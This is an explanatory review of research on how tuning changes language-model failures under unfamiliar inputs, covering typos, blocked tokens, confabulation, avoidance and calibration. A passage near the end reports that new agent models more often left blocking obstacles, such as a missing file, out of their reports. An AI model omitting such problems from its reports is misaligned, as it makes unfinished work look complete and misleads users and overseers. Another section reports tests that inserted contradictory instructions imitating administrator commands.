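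The decline isn't abrupt either. In a separate comparison on four languages, the tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 54% of the mathematics problems with 10% typos, 43% with 40% and 39% with 70%. These measurements are far apart, but if accuracy never rises as typos increase, any sudden drop between the 10% and 40% rates could be at most 11 points. With random typos, which ignore the keyboard layout, the model solved only 47%, 26% and 12%. The larger loss may come from pretraining, since web text contains many human typos but few random ones.

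How fast accuracy fell also depended on the language of the question. At a typo rate of 10%, the OLMo models, whose pretraining data is mostly English, lost 3% of their English score and 16% of their Russian score, averaged over tasks. Gemma lost nothing in English and 12% in Russian. This suggests that the rate of decline depends partly on how well pretraining covered the language, but the comparison does not separate base from tuned models.

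Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested 18 language models at 13 levels of noise, enough to show the shape of the response curve. They randomly deleted up to half the words or replaced up to half the characters in English sentences, then recorded how much each model's next-token probabilities changed. Some of the models are base and some are tuned, and Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested in both versions.

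When Tao and colleagues deleted words, the models followed almost the same smooth curve. The typical spread between models was 2.0% of the average, and differences between models accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in response. Replacing characters raised the spread to 4.8%, which the team attributes to tokenisation, because one wrong letter can break a word into several unrelated tokens and models split words differently. If tuning made the response to noise bend sharply, the tuned models should have stood apart from the others.

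However, the measure starts at 1 and cannot fall below about 0.31, so even quite different responses can lie close together relative to the average. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the curves, the spread for deleted words rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. They also measured changes in next-token probabilities rather than accuracy. Since small losses per token compound over a long answer, smooth curves do not rule out a sudden drop in the accuracy of whole answers.

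Rewording a prompt tests how much a model's performance varies between prompts that ask for the same thing. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tuned four Llama and Qwen base models themselves, so they knew what the tuning contained. They trained the models on 48 datasets, then used several wordings of each task to test them on 11 other datasets, from types of task left out of training. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer.

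The smallest Llama model averaged 0.05 before tuning, 0.19 with four examples in the prompt and 0.48 after ordinary instruction tuning. The tuned model averaged 0.63 on the best wordings but only 0.21 on the worst. Training on many wordings, one at a time, raised the worst-case score to 0.36. Across all the training methods tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still as high as 40–57% of performance.

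The untuned model failed on nearly all the wordings, so a bad wording could lower its accuracy only slightly. Tuning raised accuracy enough to make the model's sensitivity to wording visible. The wordings do not get steadily further from the training data, so the gap shows how much accuracy varies between wordings, not how fast it falls with distance from that data.

Robustness training can itself fail off-distribution. One of the methods penalised the model for giving different outputs to two wordings of the same prompt. On new examples of the training tasks, this made the two Llama models more consistent across wordings than any other method did. On unseen tasks the advantage disappeared, and the smaller model was less consistent than with any other method that trained on several wordings.

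### Blocking the model's preferred words

A model may also have to continue from text that it would be unlikely to write itself. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested this by blocking the one, two, four or eight most probable next tokens whenever the most probable one would start a new word. Each model then had to use the most probable token left. They did not block tokens in the middle of a word, because doing so mostly produced broken text.

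They then took the questions each model normally answers correctly and measured the share it still got right. This retention rate starts at 100% for every model, so differences in starting accuracy don't complicate the comparison as they do in the typo results. Retention on GSM8K was as follows.

| Model | Base, one token blocked | Tuned, one token blocked | Tuned, eight tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
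| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

Here the base models declined more abruptly than their tuned versions. The base models lost between 75 and 92 points at the first step, and with eight tokens blocked they all retained less than 8%. The tuned Gemma model lost only 10 points at the first step. The tuned Qwen and OLMo models still lost more than half of their correct answers, so their decline was abrupt too.

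Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, because its tuned version did no better than its base version. Kamijo and colleagues looked at 64 problems that the tuned model normally solved but failed with one token blocked. Most of the failures were visible breakdowns, such as a short calculation repeating until the model reached its length limit. Raising the limit did not help. Tuning did help the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which kept 75% of its normal accuracy with one token blocked, compared with 36% before tuning.

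Size also mattered in the Qwen family, though not consistently. With one token blocked, the 32-billion-parameter base model retained 59% and its tuned version 93%. With eight blocked, they retained 13% and 74%. The half-billion-parameter model retained 6% with or without tuning. The larger models and most of the other sizes were tested on only 100 questions each, so small differences between them mean little.

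Tuned models might have done better because blocking disturbed them less. Kamijo and colleagues checked this by measuring injected surprisal:

ΔS = log₂ P(preferred token) − log₂ P(forced token)

The disturbance is 3 bits if the preferred token has a probability of 0.8 and the forced one 0.1, but only 1 bit if the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Tuned models tend to put more probability on their first choice, so blocking it pushes them further from what they would normally write. In the three families where tuning helped, the tuned models had the larger disturbance and still kept more of their correct answers. Like Kirk and colleagues' results, this is evidence against the idea that a narrower model must lose accuracy faster.

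This test leaves the input alone but forces words into the model's output. Even if the question is ordinary, the model has to continue an answer it would not have begun that way. Something similar happens when software bans certain words or imposes a format. The tuned model coped better with these unfamiliar beginnings, although RLHF trains a model on responses it wrote itself, which might be expected to make it cope worse. A question about an obscure subject is a different problem, because the model may lack the knowledge, and recovering from an awkward phrase would not supply it.

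The results on other tasks support this distinction. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, tuning made little difference in any model family, and the Llama base model retained slightly more accuracy than its tuned version (53% against 45%). The benefit seems to be specific to solving problems in several steps. It may even come from these models' extensive practice at mathematics during post-training. The multiple-choice result is hard to interpret because blocking can remove the letter of the correct answer. In programming tests, nearly every answer failed for both base and tuned models because a blocked keyword often has no substitute.

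### A cliff made of different questions

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built a test set with five levels of severity from 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Six kinds of change leave the right answer the same: paraphrases, typos, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and contradictory instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to point out the problem. After automatic checks, the set had 4,473 questions.

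The accuracy of four tuned models declined gently up to level 4 and then dropped at level 5. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94% to 46%, GPT-4o mini from 89% to 41%, and Microsoft's small phi4-mini from 72% to 41%.

The sharp drop at level 5, after what looks like a gradual decline, coincides with a change in the kind of question. For most kinds of change, a higher level means more of the same, such as more typos, but the unanswerable questions are of a different type at each level. At level 1 they leave out necessary information, and the models recognised the problem at least 92% of the time. At level 5 they rest on an impossible premise. Three of the models flagged only 7–8% of these, and phi4-mini flagged 47%. The models usually did the arithmetic anyway and gave a number.

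Golsefid's results by type of change narrow down the source of the drop for the two strongest models. Neither model fell below 80% of its original accuracy at any level for paraphrases, typos, formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background, which for o4-mini means an accuracy of at least 78%. Much of o4-mini's drop to 65% overall at level 5 must therefore come from the impossible premises and the contradictory instructions. The contradictory instructions also change in kind at the highest level, where they imitate commands from an administrator instead of hinting at a wrong method.

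The weaker models did have trouble with changes of a single kind. GPT-4o mini fell below 80% of its original accuracy at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, and phi4-mini did so at the second level of typos. These are better candidates for an early, steep decline, though falling below 80% does not show how large the drop was. Golsefid tested no base models, so the results cannot show whether tuning made any of these drops steeper. A base model might also do the arithmetic when a problem's premise is impossible.

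### What tuning does to the slope

Tuning often raises accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments do not show that it generally makes accuracy fall faster. Whether tuned or base models lose more depends on the kind of shift. With typos, tuned models often lose at least as many points as base models, though this may be no larger a share of their original accuracy. With blocked words, most of the tuned models lose far less than base models on mathematics and about as much on factual recall. In the two comparisons with the largest GSM8K gaps, the base models lose more when the subject changes from school mathematics to clinical calculations.

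The evidence that safety training in particular makes accuracy fall faster is even weaker. Janiak and colleagues' models trained with safety data declined in factuality at about the same rate as the model trained without it. But none of these experiments measured the accuracy of matched base and tuned models at finely spaced levels of input unfamiliarity, so a sharp drop within a narrow range could have gone undetected.

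## From visible breakdown to fluent invention

A reader can catch some of a language model's errors without knowing the subject. One is repetition, such as when a model asked for the past mayors of a small town writes the same name forty times. Most readers would also notice degenerate text, in which the words change but a pattern repeats. For example, the model might write a run of web addresses that differ by one letter, or restate the same three facts in new sentences.

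Confabulation is much harder to spot. The model gives a list of plausible names, and only someone who knew the town's history or checked its records could tell they were false. If the model abstains, the question also goes unanswered, but the reader knows that and can look elsewhere.

The argument that tuning makes failures more abrupt assumes that a tuned model invents an answer where its base model would have visibly broken down. Testing this assumption requires sorting the failures by type.

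### Making models run out of knowledge

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) proposed that repetition, degenerate text and confabulation are all fallbacks that a model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They suspected that the choice of fallback depends on the model's strength, with stronger models being those with more parameters, longer pretraining or added instruction tuning.

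Their main test, TriviaFacts, is designed to make models run out of knowledge. It has 95 questions about well-known lists, and each prompt asks for 25 items when far fewer exist. One prompt reads "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." for the model to continue. The rings have five colours, so a model that names all five still has 20 lines to fill.

Ivgi and colleagues checked each item against the true list. They labelled its first appearance as correct or as a hallucination, their word for confabulation, and every later appearance as a repetition. They also recorded whether the model stopped early, changed the topic or lost the list format.

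Asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model named the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then repeated the last four until the list was full. That gave 8 correct items, 5 hallucinations and 12 repetitions. The five hallucinated items are real objects that orbit the Sun, so the hallucination count includes near misses as well as pure inventions.

They added three other tests:

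- 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia.
- The same questions with an invented person or thing as the subject, such as a request for manga by the non-existent artist Haru Tanemura.
- Biographies of 125 people, from the very famous to the very obscure.

The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Pythia was especially useful because its developers trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same way and released copies saved during pretraining.

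Larger Pythia models gave more correct items, repeated themselves less and confabulated more. On questions about invented subjects, where every specific answer is false, confabulations made up about 15% of answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of answers from larger ones. None of the models abstained. In biographies of very obscure people, the larger models made more factual claims and more false ones.

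Longer pretraining had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. As pretraining went on, both its correct answers and its confabulations increased.

Instruction tuning shifted failures in the same direction, with tuned models generally repeating less and confabulating more than their base versions. The change was modest in Dolly, a lightly tuned version of Pythia, and much larger in the OLMo and Llama families, which had gone through more tuning. Differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the change, because each tuned model was compared with its own base model. However, these comparisons do not show which part of the tuning caused it.

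### The model that stopped early

The tuned version of Llama 3 70B was an exception. It produced fewer items of every kind, including confabulations, than its base version because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. But the share of its items that were confabulations was about the same as before tuning, or slightly higher, so a reader would have no more reason to trust any one item.

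Tuning makes it easier for a model to stop writing, because tuned models learn to finish their replies. Developers usually pretrain on sequences of fixed length, so base models rarely produce the token that marks the end of a text. A base model that has used up its knowledge therefore keeps writing until it reaches a length limit. A tuned model can stop when its knowledge runs out, but most of the tuned models in this experiment still filled the list.

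When Ivgi and colleagues told the tuned models to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all of them confabulated more than they had without the instruction. For base models, the researchers put three short lists in the prompt, each of which ended when the true answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo abstained only slightly more often. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to a new topic instead of filling the list, so examples helped some base models stop instead of inventing answers.

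### How much the test itself contributes

Part of the trade between repetition and confabulation comes from the design of the test. For every list,

correct + confabulated + repeated + missing = 25

The true list has far fewer than 25 items, which limits how many correct items a model can give. Once it has given them all, it can repeat itself less only by confabulating more or leaving lines empty. If tuning only discouraged repetition, this test would show more confabulation even if the model were no more likely to invent things in ordinary use.

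Ivgi and colleagues partly dealt with this by removing the number from the prompt, leaving "The following colors are in the Olympic rings". Repetitions still fell from 16.4 per list in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while confabulations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The request for 25 items therefore does not explain the whole effect of size. This comparison used base models, so the evidence on tuning still comes mainly from the tests that specified 25 items.

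The prompt may also suit base models better than tuned ones. A half-written numbered list is ordinary text for a base model to continue, but an odd message to send an assistant. That could help explain why some tuned models lost the list format more often than their base versions.

The kind of error can even change without any training. In most of the experiments, the model always produced its most probable next token. When Ivgi and colleagues sampled with more randomness, the same Pythia model repeated itself less, confabulated more and gave fewer correct answers. Someone comparing a base model and a tuned model at different sampling settings could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of tuning.

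Tuning doesn't always remove visible breakdown, either. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked the preferred words of a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, most of the failures they inspected were loops or other visible breakdowns. The kind of error also depends on model size, length of pretraining, sampling and how the model is disturbed.

### The order of failures within one answer

The planet list went from correct items to false ones and then to repetition. Ivgi and colleagues found the same order across the 14 models in this analysis, which ranged from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to Llama 3 70B. In each model, the order was much more regular than in random shuffles of the same labels.

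Some of this regularity comes from the labels. A repetition can only come after the item it repeats, whereas a random shuffle can put the repetition first. But the labelling doesn't force correct items to come before false ones, so that part of the order reflects how the models use up their knowledge.

This order makes visible breakdown a poor early warning, even in a base model. The planet list already contained five false entries when it began to loop, though the loop could lead a careful reader to check them. A tuned model that ended its list after Juno would have given the same false entries without the loop that might have exposed them.

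Ivgi and colleagues also conclude that the drift towards degenerate text is continuous. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B writes a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky. The model starts with accurate facts about her films and invents names for her parents. It then lists her films again in slightly different words, and ends by repeating earlier sentences exactly.

To measure the drift, they divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia biographies of up to 512 tokens typically score between 0.7 and 0.8. The models' biographies fell below that range as they got longer, and those from the weaker models dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. The ratio for Llama 3 8B also fell, but more slowly.

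A smooth decline in this ratio is weak evidence that the change is gradual, because the ratio covers the whole text so far. Suppose a model writes 100 normal tokens, 75 of them different, and then suddenly starts repeating them exactly. The ratio is 0.75 at token 100, 0.50 at token 150 and 0.25 at token 300. It falls smoothly even though the model changed suddenly. Averaging over many biographies would smooth the curve further if their loops began at different points. The reworded sentences in the Pataky biography are better evidence of a gradual change, but they come from one example. Calculating the ratio separately for each block of 50 tokens would distinguish a gradual drift from a sudden loop more clearly.

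All of this concerns the length of an answer, whereas the claim about abrupt failure concerns how far the input lies from training. To see a sudden change in the kind of error, an experimenter would need to make the questions stranger in steps and record the share of failures that are confabulations at each step. Here are two invented models:

| Level of shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
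| Model C: share of failures that are confabulations | 10% | 12% | 15% | 80% | 85% |
| Model D: share of failures that are confabulations | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model C switches suddenly from visible breakdown to invention between levels 3 and 4. Model D invents answers nearly every time it fails, even on familiar questions, so it has no such switch. The comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that tuning moves a model towards D, but they give no evidence that it creates a jump like C's. Model D's failures may still seem abrupt to a user, because fluent true answers are followed by fluent false ones that look no different.

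### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Testing models on steadily harder questions comes closer to the experiment this requires. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models this way: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience project.

They tested models on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by shifting the times in a conference schedule. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

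Zhou and colleagues rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using the percentage of people survey participants expected to get it wrong. The anagram "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. They then classified the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

The avoidant group includes replies that admit a lack of knowledge, refusals on ethical grounds, and output that nobody could interpret as an answer, such as an unrelated continuation of the prompt. Untuned models mostly avoided questions in this last way, breaking down visibly without any sign that they recognised the limits of their knowledge.

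Tuned models were correct more often, and their results changed less when the wording changed. They also avoided far fewer questions and gave more incorrect answers. In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family showed a weaker change in the same direction.

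GPT models differ in size as well as tuning, so Zhou and colleagues also compared untuned and tuned models in the LLaMA and BLOOM families. These include nine exact pairs, three from LLaMA and six from BLOOM, in which both versions had the same size and pretraining. The tuned models again avoided much less and gave many more incorrect answers. To separate this from the change in accuracy, the researchers looked only at the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculated

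incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

The share of failures in which the model gave an answer rose with both model size and tuning, which agrees with the results from Ivgi and colleagues on very different tasks.

More wrong answers need not mean that each answer is less trustworthy. Take two invented models, each of which receives 100 questions:

| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Failures with an answer | Answers that are correct |
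|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 50% |
| Tuned | 50 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 56% |

The tuned model gives twice as many wrong answers, but each answer it gives is slightly more likely to be right. Whether it is the better tool depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A student who wants hints would probably prefer the tuned model. A clerk copying figures into official records might be safer with one that fails visibly 60 times, if someone checks the answers it does give.

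Ideally, a model would avoid more questions as they became harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this, in a few models and tasks. Errors became more common on harder questions, but avoidance mostly did not. The models also made mistakes on questions that people rated as very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions.

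Zhou and colleagues scored each model by how closely its results matched a step, with success on every question up to some difficulty and failure on every harder one. For a smoothly falling accuracy curve, this score depends on the steepest slope. Tuned models scored lower than untuned ones for correctness, so their accuracy fell less abruptly as questions got harder. The researchers count the lower score as a fault, because with a sharp boundary people would know which questions they could safely ask. Difficulty for people is not the same as distance from a model's training data, but the result is still evidence against the idea that tuning generally makes failures more abrupt.

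### What human checkers missed

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices the error. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark the models' answers as correct, incorrect, avoidant or unsure. People rarely accepted wrong answers as correct on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking takes little effort. Elsewhere, they often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard.

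Most participants were not experts, and a geographer would presumably catch more of the false city names. But people often ask a model about things they do not know, so non-experts are a reasonable group to study. The survey supports the claim that readers miss confabulations, though it was not designed to measure how much worse they are at catching a tuned model's errors than a base model's.

### Whether safety training caused the change

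Zhou and colleagues list the kinds of training each model received, which allows a rough test of whether the shift from avoidance to wrong answers requires safety training. The tuned BLOOM models were trained on a mixture of ordinary tasks, and text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, but neither had safety training. Both show the shift, so safety training is not necessary for it.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the first model in their GPT series with safety fine-tuning, and it also had an output filter. It avoided slightly more questions than text-davinci-003. GPT-4 had more kinds of safety training and avoided almost none. Avoidance therefore neither rose nor fell consistently with the amount of safety training, though these models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that training.

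A more likely cause is the general pressure to be helpful. Zhou and colleagues suggest that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. Safety data could add to that pressure or reduce it, depending on how the developer's examples treat questions the model cannot answer.

### Newer models

Outside researchers questioned how broadly these results apply. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), pointed out that anagrams and long additions are unusually hard for language models and that few people use them for such tasks. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the models dated from 2023. He tried some of the prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and found that it did significantly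 better on problems GPT-4 had failed.

In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The o1 models often spent 50 seconds or more on very hard questions and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The o1-preview model unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples show that the behaviour persisted in newer models, but not how common it was. The hard questions came from the most difficult 1% of the test, and all four models are now about two years old.

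In a more recent experiment, *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) tested MedGemma, a model that interprets medical images, on photographs of retinas and skin lesions and on a set of radiology images. They kept only the cases that the model got right with high confidence, then degraded the images with noise or blur in 14 steps. The last step replaced the image with a black rectangle. At every step, the model could choose a diagnosis or answer, or choose to abstain.

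For each set of images, they defined the breaking point as the first step at which the rate of confident correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. The table shows what the model did at that step.

| Images | Degradation | Breaking point | Gave an answer | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | Step 4 | 64.8% | 37.9% |
| Retina | Blur | Step 7 | 16.0% | 8.6% |
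| Skin | Noise | Step 3 | 100% | 63.6% |
| Skin | Blur | Step 5 | 100% | 65.0% |
| Radiology | Noise | Step 8 | 84.4% | 17.2% |
| Radiology | Blur | Step 7 | 86.7% | 19.5% |

MedGemma almost never abstained on skin lesions. It diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, for all 346 black rectangles shown in place of the lesions. It also answered 113 of 128 yes-or-no questions about radiology images that had been blacked out. Some of those answers were right, but only because of the wording of the question or luck.

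With the retina images, the model seemed more cautious, abstaining on all 256 black rectangles when the abstention option came last. When Hao and Floresca moved that option to the beginning or the middle of the list, the model never abstained on black images. If they had tested only one order, they could have wrongly concluded that the model reliably recognized missing evidence. The low figure for blurred retinas also depends on a choice of method, rising from 16.0% to 71.9% under another reasonable definition of the breaking point.

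Corrupting characters in the radiology questions, instead of damaging the image, also produced more wrong answers than abstentions. Accuracy fell as low as 43.8%, but the model never abstained on more than 13.3% of the questions.

The experiment did not include an untuned version of MedGemma, so it cannot show whether tuning caused any of this. The researchers also read the model's answer only from the probabilities of the permitted letters, so the test compares answering with abstaining and cannot detect visible breakdown such as repetition or garbled text. The breaking point marks where performance crossed a chosen threshold, but does not measure how steeply it fell there.

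Models that carry out long tasks can also hide a failure by leaving something out. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two of the company's tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. This differs from confabulation because the model need not state anything false and may have all the information it needs to report the problem. The effect on the user is similar, since a report that omits the missing file can make unfinished work look complete.

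The comparison is between successive tuned models, so it cannot isolate the effect of tuning. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, whereas Ivgi and colleagues failed to reduce confabulation in older models by asking them to list only facts they were sure of.

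## Does the model still signal that it may be wrong?

A fluent false answer may still come with signs of uncertainty, which software can use to withhold the answer, look up a source or refer the question to a person. If fine-tuning weakens these signs, the software will accept errors that it would otherwise have checked.

### Three signs of doubt

The most direct sign is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

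p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of 0.65 and a geometric mean of 0.87.

The geometric mean of token probabilities can hide doubt in a long answer. Suppose a model replies in a full sentence, giving ten routine tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the first token of a name a probability of 0.65. The mean is about 0.95, although the model gave other names a 35% chance.

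A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The model's answer, called its stated confidence, is generated text and may not match its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either one can be accurate when the other is not, and that users see only the text.

The third sign is disagreement between repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure it. They sample several answers to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate

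semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all name Lyon as someone's birthplace, the entropy is 0, however differently they are worded. If five name Lyon, three Lille and two Nice, it is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. The method can't catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

### Measuring whether confidence is accurate

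Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, then calculate

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

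A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one scores 1, even if it is far too confident.

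If only the ECE is bad, a developer can fix it by rescaling the model's confidence. Rescaling won't help if the AUROC is close to 0.5, because the confidence then barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

### How a slow decline becomes a sudden failure

Suppose a company has a person check every answer with confidence below 0.95. Two hypothetical models, E and F, both fall gradually from 95% to 75% accuracy over five levels of increasingly unusual questions. Model E has confidence below 0.95 on 80% of its errors at every level. Model F does too at the first three levels, but at levels 4 and 5 it has confidence below 0.95 on only 20% of its errors.

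| Level of shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 questions, both models | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Unchecked errors, model E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unchecked errors, model F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 20 |

From level 3 to level 4, model F's errors rise by 5 per 100 questions, but the number of errors that get past the check rises by 13. The company's customers would see a sudden failure, although the model's accuracy had barely changed.

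If a model's confidence never flagged any errors, unchecked errors would rise steadily from 5 to 25, without a jump. Users might still be surprised, because nothing would warn them that the questions had become harder. Finding a jump like model F's requires measuring confidence at several levels of shift. Most comparisons of base and tuned models use a single set of questions, so they can show that tuning weakens the signal but not that it disappears suddenly.

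### GPT-4 before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains an early example of this weakening. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, but the match was much weaker after tuning.

Tuned models can differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

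Developers have since largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. The evidence on newer models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who need open models to compare versions before and after tuning.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

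Huang, Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026). They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their tuned versions. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. The models always produced their most probable next token. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95.

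Tuning increased the number of confident errors 10- to 35-fold. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in every pair, with the largest increase, 15-fold, in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The shares in this table were calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
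|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors rose partly because the tuned models were confident more often, whether right or wrong. Mistral-7B gave 2,475 confident answers before tuning and 5,499 after. Its number of confident errors rose fourteenfold, but the share of its confident answers that were wrong rose only about sixfold. Across the five pairs, that share rose by a factor of 3 to 10.

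An automatic filter run over thousands of questions will let through fourteen times as many errors. If a user sees a single confident answer from Mistral-7B, the chance that it is wrong is about 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 25.

Measured accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, even though tuning usually helps models answer questions. The prompt format may be responsible, since the base models got two worked examples before each question, while the tuned models got an instruction in their chat format. The scoring program may also have missed some right answers phrased in unexpected ways. But scoring mistakes probably don't account for the confident errors, because two people checked 500 of them and judged 493 plainly false.

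A more serious problem is that the paper's own counts disagree. In a separate breakdown by dataset, Mistral-7B makes 63 confident errors before tuning and 1,630 after, and its accuracy rises from about 36% to 48%, whereas in the first set of figures it falls from 52% to 42%. By the breakdown's counts, the share of confident answers that are wrong rises fourteenfold, from 1.1% to 15.4%. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. In a further test, 25.4% of the tuned Mistral model's confident answers were wrong. This supports the first set of figures for the tuned model but doesn't show which set is right for the base model. Confident errors increase greatly in every version, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

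### Which questions draw confident errors

PopQA records the monthly Wikipedia views for each question's subject. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 views. These subjects are obscure, but many are not completely unknown, so their names may be familiar enough for the models to answer without having learned the fact.

Popularity roughly measures distance from the pretraining data, so it is the closest thing in the study to a scale of distribution shift. The problem peaked in the middle of that scale, so it did not simply grow as subjects became more obscure. The peak does not show whether confidence stopped tracking accuracy at a particular point.

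### When a model repeats the same false answer

Asking a tuned model the same question again often failed to expose its errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had answered confidently but wrongly, and for 68.4% of these errors the model kept giving the same false name. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, so after tuning it could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

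It is unclear whether the 0.51 covers all answers or only confident ones. A three-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.86, so repeated samples will mostly agree on it whether it is right or wrong. If the 0.51 covers only such answers, part of the drop comes from selecting them. Among sampled confident answers from two tuned models, agreement between repeated answers had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. The entropy of the model's final output probabilities had higher AUROCs, 0.686 and 0.732, so some signal of error remained.

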